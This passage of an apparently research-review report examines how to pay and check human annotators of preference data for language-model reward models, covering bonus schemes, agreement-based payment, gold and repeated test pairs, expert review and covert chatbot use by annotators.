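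The bonus helped only on tasks where people who spent longer did better, which the researchers call effort-responsive. It didn't help with handwriting, where people were already 95% accurate without a bonus and had little room to improve. It also didn't help with accented speech, where people were only 75% accurate but apparently couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

Bonus size mattered up to a point. In the typo task, workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus, but a five-cent bonus made no real difference. This may explain why an earlier study found little effect from a three-cent bonus on a 30-cent task. It may also explain the 2013 result, because that study's smallest bonus was four times the base payment and every group received a bonus.

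People who had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found improved by about the same amount, although the result for 25% fell just short of statistical significance. A target of 100% brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. People with the 25% target also found 1.9 more typos than people who had to find "at least 5", even though the two targets were nearly the same because the article had 20 typos. Those with the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe because they didn't know how many typos they needed.

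Unlike Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues found that paying more also improved the work. An unconditional extra dollar led people to find 1.3 more typos, the same gain as the performance bonus produced. But it raised the cost to $1.50 a person, compared with $0.97 when people had to earn the bonus.

The researchers think that workers treat even ordinary pay as depending on quality, because a client on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work and pay nothing. When they guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one typo, people with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Their model of a worker's choice is

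expected benefit = p × P(base payment given q) + b × P(bonus given q) − cost of producing q

where q is the quality of the work, p the base payment and b the bonus. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. A guarantee makes the first probability 1 at almost any quality, which removes one of the reasons to try harder. By the same reasoning, fear of dismissal could raise effort among annotators, but only on the aspects of their work that they think the company checks.

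These results suggest that a bonus will improve preference labels where more effort leads to a better judgment. A bonus should help annotators find invented citations, which is much like looking for typos. It is less likely to help them judge a proof they can't follow, a task more like transcribing speech they can't make out. When annotators compare two poems, more time may change their choice without making it better by any agreed standard.

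The same reasoning may explain why the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect. Most people may have thought they couldn't earn it, and many didn't know enough to catch the errors.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better. For preference labels, the trial needs a standard for judging quality, such as the choice the same annotator makes after a thorough second look. Annotators who take longer may do better for other reasons, so randomly assigning more or less time would show more clearly whether the extra time helps.

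### Threshold bonuses and proportional pay

A developer who wants to pay for effort can't observe it directly. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard: annotators choose how much effort to make, and someone else bears most of the cost if it is too little. Liu and colleagues model this as a game. The company first offers a contract that sets a payment w according to the results of n checked items. The annotator then picks the effort rate η that maximises the average of

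G(w) − E(η)

where G is the value of the money to the annotator and E is the cost of the effort. The company wants to maximise μ(η) − w, where μ is the value of the data. The model assumes that each extra dollar is worth slightly less than the one before, so annotators dislike uncertain pay. It also assumes that extra effort never gets cheaper as effort rises.

A check might test whether the annotator repeats an earlier choice or agrees with an expert. Each checked item passes with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is the annotator's effort and c, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the result depends on that effort. The paper compares two simple contracts. A threshold contract adds a fixed bonus if enough items pass, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the share that pass.

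For example, suppose that c = 1. The threshold contract pays a $100 bonus if at least 85% of the checked items pass, and the linear contract pays $2 for every percentage point above 50%. The table gives the average extra pay at three effort rates.

| Effort rate | Threshold bonus, 20 checks | Threshold bonus, 200 checks | Linear pay, any number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $65 | $55 | $70 |
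| 80% | $87 | $99 | $80 |
| 90% | $98 | $100 | $90 |

An annotator who raises their effort from 80% to 90% gains about $12 on average from the threshold bonus with 20 checks, but only about $1 with 200. If they would want at least $5 for the extra effort, they will make it with 20 checks but not with 200. More checks identify annotators who are safely above the threshold more reliably, so those annotators have less reason to stay that far above it. As the number of checks grows, the annotator's best choice moves towards the lowest effort that still earns the bonus almost every time. Linear pay adds $10 for the same improvement, however many items the company checks.

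The company could raise the threshold until it sits just below the effort it wants. Careful annotators would then sometimes miss the bonus by bad luck, and because they dislike that risk, the company would have to pay them more to accept the contract. Liu and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. They prove that the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks at these rates:

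- threshold bonus: Θ(1/√(I n log n))
- linear pay: Θ(1/(I n))

The symbol Θ means that, for large n, the shortfall stays within constant multiples of the expression. The Fisher information, I, measures how much one check reveals about effort. Here it equals c²/(1 − c²η²), with η at its ideal level. Doubling the number of checks halves the shortfall under linear pay but cuts it by only about a third under a threshold bonus. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes ten times as many checks under linear pay, while under a threshold bonus a company that starts from 100 checks would need more than 50 times as many.

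The paper also proves that no contract can improve on the linear rate. An earlier result favoured threshold bonuses, whose shortfall shrinks exponentially if annotators can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. This is because checks soon distinguish an annotator who tries on half the items from one who tries on all of them. Real annotators, however, can reduce their effort gradually, which is much harder to detect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold result from counts of passed items to a broad class of statistical estimates of effort, and finds the same drift towards the threshold.

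These rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 or 50 checks. Liu and colleagues compared the contracts in simulations, not with paid annotators. Linear pay approached the ideal faster, but that result depends on assumptions about how people value money and effort. If annotators cared only about their average pay and not about risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with a single check.

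The model's assumption that careless labels are chosen at random is a more serious problem for preference data. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass every consistency check and earn the maximum under either contract. Linear pay is a sensible default if the quality measure can detect such habits, but otherwise a stronger incentive only makes them more profitable.

### Paying annotators for agreement

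Annotators can be paid for quality without knowing the right answer by comparing their reports with each other. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pay depends on how well a person's report predicts someone else's report on the same item. If others report honestly and a person's judgment is evidence of what those others will report, an honest report earns the most on average. For a choice between two answers that are equally likely to win, this amounts to paying annotators when their choices match.

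Careful work is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, but there may be other equilibria. The table shows each annotator's average pay per pair under three rules. It assumes that careful annotators find the better answer 84% of the time, the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and the screen shuffles the order of the answers separately for each person.

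| What two annotators do | $1 per match | Match minus chance, answers named A and B | Match minus chance, answers named "longer" and "shorter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge with care | $0.73 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| One judges with care, the other picks the longer | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Both pick the left-hand answer | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Both pick the longer answer | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0 |

When annotators are paid $1 each time their choice matches a partner's, an annotator whose partner is careful earns 23 cents more on average by being careful too. If that is worth the effort, both stay careful. But if both always picked the longer answer, each would earn $1 every time without reading the answers. They could settle on this without talking to each other, because length is an obvious thing to go by. Paying for agreement can therefore strengthen shared habits that agreement rates don't reveal.

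Later mechanisms try to avoid rewarding annotators for agreeing without effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh published an influential version in 2013. It pays two annotators when their answers to a shared item match, but subtracts a payment if their answers to different items also match. Annotators who give the same answer to everything match equally often in both cases and earn nothing. This works well for questions such as whether a photo contains a bicycle, where everyone could say "no" every time.

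The correction helps much less with preference labels. If the two answers are named A and B arbitrarily, choices on unrelated pairs match half the time however annotators choose. The mechanism therefore subtracts 50 cents from every row, and picking the longer answer still pays more than careful work.

A developer can fix this case by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" before making the correction, as in the last column. People who always pick the longer answer then match on unrelated pairs too, so they earn nothing. However, the developer has to know about the shortcut in advance, and each new one, such as favouring bullet points or a confident tone, needs its own correction. The method also reduces pay for annotators who honestly prefer longer answers. If careful annotators chose the longer answer 70% of the time, their choices on unrelated pairs would match 58% of the time,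 and their pay would fall from 23 to 15 cents even if they agreed as often as before.

Adding expert checks to a payment for matches may not be enough either. Suppose everyone picks the longer answer, and on some pairs the developer pays for matching a careful expert instead of another annotator. An annotator who switches to careful work gains 23 cents on each of the expert's pairs but loses 50 cents on each of the others. Switching pays off only if the expert labels more than two thirds of all pairs, even if careful work takes no extra effort. It is cheaper to pay a flat rate on most pairs and a bonus only for those an expert has labelled.

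Paying annotators for matching each other also causes problems when their tastes differ. If 60% of careful annotators prefer one answer, two of them agree only 52% of the time, so at a dollar per match, careful work earns two cents more per pair than guessing. The incentive nearly disappears on close pairs, which take the most work to judge. Annotators with the minority taste match a careful colleague 40% of the time if they answer honestly and 60% if they report what they think most people prefer. A developer who pays for matches may collect guesses about popular opinion instead of annotators' own preferences.

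### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that does not automatically penalise a minority view. Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. The score for a person's own answer is

log(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

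The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who prefers the blunter of two answers will usually expect that preference to be more common than someone who prefers the other answer would. They should therefore expect their own answer to be more popular than the average prediction. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group of respondents, answering honestly is the best choice if everyone else is honest.

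Bayesian truth serum works better against a shortcut that everyone knows about. If all annotators pick the longer answer and predict that the others will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so the answer scores log 1, or zero. The method fails if careful annotators don't expect the shortcut, because those who use it then score higher. Suppose that careful annotators are evenly split on a pair but 20% of all annotators always pick the longer answer. The longer answer then gets 60% of the choices. If people predicted 50% on average, choosing it scores log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and choosing the shorter answer scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22.

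The method is also expensive for preference data. Annotators have to make a prediction as well as a choice, and each pair needs many annotators, whereas developers often collect only one label per pair.

No published trial appears to have paid people by either method for comparing language models' answers. Liu and colleagues list agreement-based payments among the existing tools for quality control, but argue that differences between annotators make such tools harder to use on preferences. Evidence from ordinary crowd work is slightly encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with four performance-based payments, in which only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference. A trial on preference labels should include many pairs in which careful judges favour the shorter answer. On other pairs, agreement could rise because annotators take more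 care or because more of them choose by length.

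## Checking effort while labels are being collected

Good pay and training encourage careful work, but a developer still has to check whether annotators are doing it. Checking during collection lets the developer retrain or replace a careless annotator before many of their labels reach the reward model. The developer can mix test items in with ordinary ones, record how annotators use the screen, ask an expert to judge some pairs again, or show annotators the same pair twice. Most of these checks come from surveys or from tasks with right answers, and several of them miss an annotator who takes the same shortcut every time.

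### Instructed questions

An instructed question specifies which option to pick, as in "Choose yellow below". To pass, an annotator has to interpret the question and report an answer, but doesn't have to recall or weigh anything. The check catches people who click without reading, but misses those who read the prompt and then skim both answers. A chatbot can also follow the instruction, so passing doesn't show that a person read the question.

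People who fail instructed questions also tend to straightline, rush, skip questions and contradict themselves, as Gummer, Roßmann and Silber found in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (2021). But excluding these people didn't change the results of their analyses. Inattention also varied partly with the setting in which people completed the survey, so one failure is weak evidence about someone's work in general. Instructed questions may detect carelessness, but they don't seem to discourage it, since in an experiment, seeing one made no difference to how people answered the rest of the survey.

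Many people who fail attention checks are paying attention. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that 61% of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found the questions controlling or annoying, and more passed when the survey gave an understandable reason for the check.

The wording of a check can also cause false alarms. Morning Consult, a polling company, tried several kinds of attention check and saw failure rates from under 1% to well over 50%. Simple sums and word associations had failure rates of 3–6%, while trick questions, such as whether people used a product that doesn't exist, had rates of 11–49%. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to think aloud while answering items with a supposedly obvious answer, similar to "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Some gave valid reasons for the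 "wrong" choice. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) warns that many attention checks fail to detect bogus respondents and also confuse legitimate ones.

Preference labelling adds another source of confusion, because prompts are full of instructions addressed to the model. An annotator who sees "please select Response 2" at the end of a prompt may reasonably treat it as part of the text to judge. Developers who use instructed questions should put them outside the prompt and explain why they are there. These questions are easy to add and can help developers remove annotators who read nothing, but the evidence doesn't support using them to measure effort.

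### Gold questions

A gold question has a known answer and looks like ordinary work. In preference data, it is a pair of answers where nearly all careful people would prefer the same one. Gold pairs detect more than instructed questions do, because an annotator has to judge the answers to pass. A failure can mean low effort or lack of knowledge, and the result alone doesn't show which.

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) lists the requirements for a good set of gold questions. The questions should have unambiguous answers, spread evenly over the options, and should resemble the ordinary work in content and structure. Annotators should rarely see the same question twice. The set also has to be small enough to afford, since experts usually write the answers and each job needs its own questions, but this conflicts with the other requirements.

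In preference data, it is also hard to find gold questions that both have clear answers and resemble the other pairs. A choice between two good poems, for example, can have no gold answer. Most pairs in several public datasets have no clear favourite, so a pair with an unambiguous answer is unusual and probably easier than the rest. An annotator may answer it correctly at a glance and guess on the close pairs, where satisficing is most likely. A high score on gold questions therefore shows care on clear pairs but may overstate the annotator's effort on the others.

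A few gold pairs are also not enough to check an annotator's effort reliably. An annotator who tosses a coin on every pair passes two gold pairs a quarter of the time. One who is careful on 80% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest has a 90% chance of passing each gold pair and an 81% chance of passing both.

Some developers tell annotators afterwards which items were tests and how they did on them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) tested this practice, called "visible gold", on tasks such as marking objects in images. Testing annotators both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. The feedback in these tasks was factual because an object is either in the image or not, but feedback on a preference can teach annotators the developer's taste.

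### Gold pairs against instructed questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of test item on preference data. They recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, in random order, and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For 45 annotators, the tests were gold pairs that looked like ordinary ones. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line that identified an attention check and specified which response to select. All the annotators knew that they would earn a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they passed.

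The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, counting a choice as correct if it matched the dataset's existing label:

| Test items | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold pairs are better than instructed questions at distinguishing high-quality annotators. This is plausible, since anyone could spot the instructed questions and save their effort for them. But each person judged only seven scored pairs. Even with the most favourable split between passers and failers among the 45 people in each group, the four-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily have produced it.

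The experiment is also an undemanding test of effort on preferences, because safety is a narrower question than overall quality and the researchers chose seven scored pairs that had relatively clear answers too. Comparing people who passed a test with those who failed measures how well the test sorts people. To learn whether hidden tests make people more careful, the researchers would need to compare the average accuracy of everyone in the two groups.

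### Letting a reward model choose the gold answers

Liu and colleagues avoid the cost of writing gold answers by using a reward model to choose them. The model estimates the probability p̂ that people prefer one answer to the other, and the developer keeps the pairs with the highest certainty,

certainty = 2 × |½ − p̂|

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when the model is sure. The gold pairs on Prolific had an estimated probability above 0.9999. To support the method, the researchers tested a reward model on six datasets. On most of them, it matched more than 90% of the recorded labels among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

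This evidence is circular if the recorded labels share a bias, because a model that has learned the bias will predict them well. In the running example, when annotators pick the longer answer on 20% of items, the reward model learns to favour length. It gives the better answer an 87% chance of winning when that answer is longer and 67% when it is shorter. Selecting the most certain pairs would then produce a gold set in which the right answer is always the longer one. An annotator who looked only at length would get a perfect score on that set and might earn a bonus.

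The Prolific experiment can't detect this problem, because reward models helped choose both the gold pairs and the scored pairs. An annotator who shared the models' biases would do well on both.

Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the model's candidates. Experts who judge the pairs without seeing the model's choice can remove wrong gold answers, but they can't restore pairs the model never proposed. So they should also add clear pairs that the model got wrong or judged with low confidence, which are the most likely to expose a bias the model has learned.

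### How annotators can identify gold questions

Annotators can spot gold questions by how often they appear, even when the content looks no different. A job has few gold questions and shows them to many people, so they appear more often than ordinary ones. Checco and colleagues designed a browser tool that exploits this. It turns each question into a short code and sends the code to a shared server, which counts how often each question has appeared. Once the counts separate into two groups, the tool marks the frequent questions as probable gold. It also recognises near matches, so it can catch questions that a program generated from a template.

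To test the idea, they replayed the records of a job in which 336 people had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that everyone used the tool, worked normally on the questions it marked and guessed on the rest. When gold questions were scarce or ordinary questions needed few judgments each, workers could have finished in a fifth of the time. The workers' measured accuracy stayed above 70%, the level below which the platform would have rejected them. In a second job with 76,183 judgments, the tool cut working time by about half.

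These were simulations, and nobody was caught cheating this way. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) estimated that the time saved would be negligible if only a tenth of the workforce took part. They also tested the tool with 244 annotators, who marked complaints about size or fit in customer reviews of shoes and clothes. When the tool correctly marked every gold question, annotators spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the others. Overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% without the tool, and total time was about the same. A tool that missed a third of the gold questions made no clear difference.

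The result is reassuring about ordinary annotators, but it doesn't show how determined cheats would behave. The participants knew they were in an experiment, and a quiz had already excluded the weakest.

Gold questions may be especially easy to spot in preference data, because developers often collect only one label per pair. If two annotators compare notes and find the same pair, they can infer that it is some kind of check. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* likewise warns that annotators flag gold questions when a small pool repeats. A larger pool helps but is expensive. In Checco and colleagues' example, raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the cost of the job. They prefer keeping annotators for longer, so that fewer people see each gold question, which may also improve the work. Developers who already give everyone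 a shared pool of ordinary pairs, as OpenAI did in 2020, can hide gold pairs in it.

### Response times and other process data

Paradata are records of how someone answers a survey, such as the time spent on each screen, the device used and mouse movements. Eckman and colleagues suggest that labelling projects should keep such records too, since they help identify satisficing in surveys.

A very short response time can rule out careful reading. Two 600-word answers take about five minutes to read, so an annotator who chooses after 30 seconds would have had to read ten times as fast. Any minimum time should therefore depend on the length of the pair. A developer can also check whether an annotator spends more time on longer pairs. Someone who takes 40 seconds over every pair, long or short, is probably judging by the opening lines or the layout.

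Long times are much weaker evidence of care, because an annotator can leave the page open and do something else. People can also work hard and still take shortcuts, as the participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment did when they used their full three minutes on stories that took far longer to read.

Careful annotators can also finish quickly. If one answer refuses a harmless request and the other fulfils it, a few seconds may be enough to choose between them. Some people also read fast. Checco and colleagues cite earlier research on people who do good work but fail quality controls because they are quicker than average. They also cite studies linking electronic monitoring at work to less trust in management and, in some cases, less effort, so close monitoring could make some annotators more careless.

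Because of these problems, timing is better used to prompt annotators than to dismiss them. Eckman and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which people who answered too fast immediately got a message about it. They slowed down and did not abandon the survey. A similar message on a labelling screen is easy to try, but the developer should check whether it changes the labels as well as the response times.

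### Expert review

Expert review means having a trusted person rejudge some of an annotator's pairs and counting how often the two agree. The pairs don't need to have obvious answers, so the developer can sample them from ordinary work, and annotators can't prepare for the review.

*How Humans Help LLMs* works out how much such a check reveals. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A, and p_e the probability that the expert does. If the annotator has effort rate η and otherwise tosses a coin, the two agree on that pair with probability ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½). Averaged over all pairs, Liu and colleagues write this as

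agreement with the expert = (1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). It is 1 if careful annotators and the expert always make the same choice, and close to 0 if most pairs are near an even split. In the running example, both find the better answer 84% of the time, so c̄ = 4 × 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.46. An annotator then agrees with the expert on 73.1% of pairs at full effort and 68.5% at an effort rate of 80%.

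Telling such similar rates apart takes a large sample. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of failing a fully careful annotator and a 5% risk of passing one who is careful on only 80% of pairs. If a and b are the two agreement rates, the number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.645 × [√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))] / (a − b))²

which comes to about 1,040. Liu and colleagues imagine an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, so the expert would have to redo more than a week's work. They reach a similar conclusion from real datasets. Even a test that used the true preference probabilities would need between 100 and 500 pairs on three of the four they studied. A company that can afford so much expert time could have the experts label the data, and would then have to decide how to check the experts.

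False alarms happen mainly when a careful annotator's taste differs from the expert's. An annotator who judges every pair carefully but shares less of the expert's taste, so that c̄ is 0.37 instead of 0.46, has the same agreement rate as a typical annotator at 80% effort. The check also fails if the expert uses the same shortcut as the annotator.

Experts can instead look for faults that don't depend on taste, such as an invented quotation in the chosen answer. They need fewer judgments this way to reach a firm conclusion about one annotator, but such faults are only part of what makes one answer better than another. Experts should record their view before they see the annotator's label.

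### Repeated pairs

Showing annotators some pairs twice removes differences in taste between people. It needs no expert and no right answer, so it works for poems as well as for facts. Liu and colleagues recommend this method, which they call self-consistency monitoring. Let δ measure how unsettled a careful annotator's preferences are, so that two careful judgments of the same pair differ with probability δ/2. Careless judgments match half the time, which gives

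self-consistency = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of choices, and one at 80% effort repeats 86%. The developer needs only about 107 repeated pairs to tell them apart. The table compares this check with others at the same 5% risks. The figure for gold pairs is based on the assumption that careful annotators get 2% of them wrong and that the developer allows up to three mistakes.

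| Check | Success rate at full effort | Success rate at 80% effort | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | 98% | 88.4% | 65 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| Expert who always finds the better answer | 84% | 77.2% | about 360 |
| Expert as accurate as a careful annotator | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 1,040 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,870 |

Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that an annotator is careful on both showings of a pair or on neither. This fits someone who always skips long pairs. If attention wanders at random, the annotator has to happen to be careful both times, so η becomes η² in the formula. The match rate at 80% effort then drops to 79%, and about 40 pairs are enough.

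Repeated pairs are more informative about effort than the same number of expert checks when 1 − δ is larger than c̄. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, but they don't measure it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64, and repeated pairs would be less informative than checks by an ordinary expert. Some of them were probably careless, so δ may be lower. A developer can estimate δ by giving repeated pairs to a few people who are unlikely to make little effort, for example because they have plenty of time and a personal interest in the answers.

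Without such an estimate, a low score could reflect either carelessness or unsettled preferences. A fully careful annotator with δ = 0.28 repeats 86% of choices, as does an annotator with δ = 0.1 who chooses at random on a fifth of the pairs. Dismissing everyone with a low score would therefore remove careful annotators with unsettled preferences too.

An annotator who recognises a repeated pair can make the same choice again without reading anything, which hides low effort. Showing the pair again much later, with the two responses' positions swapped, makes this harder. No published trial seems to have tested repeated pairs on annotators whose effort was known, so the case for them is theoretical, although survey researchers have long used the same idea.

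### Gold pairs that a shortcut gets wrong

All these sample sizes assume that careless annotators choose at random. The next table shows the expected scores of annotators who pick the longer answer instead. It assumes that δ = 0.1, that careful annotators never make mistakes on gold pairs, and that the longer answer is better in half of the ordinary pairs.

| Annotator | Repeats own choice | Passes gold, longer answer right | Passes gold, shorter answer right | Agrees with expert |
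|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 95% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Tosses a coin on 20% of pairs | 86% | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| Picks the longer on 20% of pairs | 96% | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Always picks the longer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, and so scores better than a careful annotator on consistency checks. They also pass every gold pair whose right answer is longer. Expert review can detect them with only about 45 pairs, because their agreement with the expert falls to 50%, but it needs about 1,040 pairs to detect someone who applies the same rule to just 20% of pairs.

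The remedy is to include gold pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the shortcut is picking the longer answer, these are pairs in which careful people clearly prefer the shorter one, perhaps because the longer one repeats itself or contains an invented fact. The set should still include pairs in which the longer answer is right, because otherwise annotators could pass by always picking the shorter one.

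Using both kinds also lets the developer separate effort from habit. Let b be the probability that an annotator who is not taking care picks the longer answer. The pass rates are

L = η + (1 − η)b when the longer answer is right

S = η + (1 − η)(1 − b) when the shorter answer is right

Adding the equations for L and S gives η = L + S − 1, and subtracting them gives L − S = (1 − η)(2b − 1). If an annotator passes 96% of the first kind of check and 84% of the second, the effort rate is 80%. The 12-point difference then gives b = 0.8, so this person picks the longer answer four times out of five when not paying attention. If the annotator tossed a coin at those times instead, L and S would be equal.

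With about 32 gold pairs of each kind, a 12-point difference for one annotator has a standard error of about seven points. Averaging over 50 annotators reduces the standard error to about one point, so the method is better at finding habits that the whole group shares, which are also the kind that do the most harm to a reward model.

A developer can build similar pairs for other shortcuts by making the wrong answer confident, well formatted or flattering. One pair can test for several shortcuts at once, but then a failure doesn't show which one the annotator took. The flaw in the wrong answer should be subtle enough that people who skim miss it, but noticeable to careful people without specialist knowledge.

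Survey researchers use a related idea to catch people who say yes to everything. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that bogus respondents tend to approve of whatever a poll asks about. A question about an unlikely behaviour can catch them, because the honest answer is almost always no. But Pew's 2026 study found that automated prescreening and matching people to voter records flagged far more potentially bogus cases than these trap questions did, so the questions probably catch only some of the people they are meant to catch.

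No published experiment on preference labels seems to have tested gold pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues did not balance their gold pairs by length. A trial could ask some participants to pick the longer answer on a random fifth of pairs and others to judge every pair carefully, then check whether the two pass rates reveal the difference between the groups. It should also include pairs on which an expert panel has separately agreed, to test whether annotators who do well on the balanced gold set also label ordinary pairs better.

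## Labels produced by language models, with and without permission

An annotator can paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and click on whichever answer it recommends. This defeats most of the checks described so far, including gold pairs that a shortcut gets wrong, because a capable chatbot does more than pick the longer answer. The developer is then paying for human preferences that actually come from a language model. Some developers openly use a language model to choose between answers, since it costs little and its choices don't get worse as a session goes on. How much harm either practice does depends on how closely the model's choices match those of careful people.

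### How often people hand over the work

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models. The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They also trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for a 2019 study. In tests, the classifier was right 97–99% of the time. The temptation to use a chatbot was unusually strong because a summary takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models on a summary task. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use chatbots and made chatbots harder to use, such as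 by disabling copy and paste.

Later studies counted different things. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in mid-2025 and recorded copying and pasting. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey without human help. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a team led by a Prolific employee also looked for agents, using the company's own detection tool. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed chatbot use directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and work records of 408 people on Prolific and used a language model to classify the conversations that took place during a paid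 study.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Mechanical Turk | Prolific and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that the classifier attributed to ChatGPT | 33–46% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants who pasted in outside text or admitted using AI | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Retraction Watch | Survey responses that Prolific's tool flagged | About 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |
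| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 41% | 6% (Prolific), 9–20% (five others) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT contributed to an answer | – | 1.0% (Prolific) |

Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, is the clear outlier. The 1% figure is the most trustworthy because it comes from records of what people asked ChatGPT during 712,930 submissions over more than three years. It could still be too high or too low. The sample included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the rate, but three quarters of them also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have.

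None of these studies gives a separate rate for preference labels, but people do use chatbots for similar work. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, and 55% involved a subjective response such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. Researchers paid for 99.6% of these submissions, including all 60 in which the conversation showed that the study had banned AI.

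ChatGPT use was also uneven across workers. About two thirds had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of all workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A labelling job may take thousands of labels from one annotator, so a single heavy user can affect a dataset much more than one would expect from a 1% average.

### A model's preference in place of a person's

The formula for careless habits, P(A) = ηp + (1 − η)b, also describes covert chatbot use. Here η is the share of labels that come from people's own careful judgment, p is the chance that such a judgment favours A, and b is the chance that the chatbot recommends A. Suppose 55% of careful judgments favour A but the chatbot always recommends B. If 10% of labels come from the chatbot, A gets 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the labels and loses its majority. Coin tosses could never have caused that reversal. If only 1% come from the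 chatbot, A still gets 54.5%.

Chatbot labels can also make a dataset look more reliable than it is. Suppose an annotator working alone and the chatbot each pick the better answer in 84% of pairs, and the chatbot gives every annotator the same recommendation. Two annotators who work independently would agree on 73% of pairs. If half of all labels come from the chatbot, agreement rises to 80% with no gain in accuracy. A majority vote of three independent annotators would be right 93% of the time, but if all three copy the chatbot, the vote would be right only 84% of the time.

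Many researchers treat speed as a warning sign of chatbot use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, heard from 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

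They also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, compared with 91% of the others), even though all the chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. Giving a preference label takes only a click, so an annotator who uses a chatbot for written comments may still produce ordinary low-effort labels.

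The wording of a written answer can show that a chatbot produced it. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) describe such answers as often overly fluent and less varied than people's own. When an annotator only chooses between A and B, there is no prose to check for these signs.

### Automated respondents and the checks they pass

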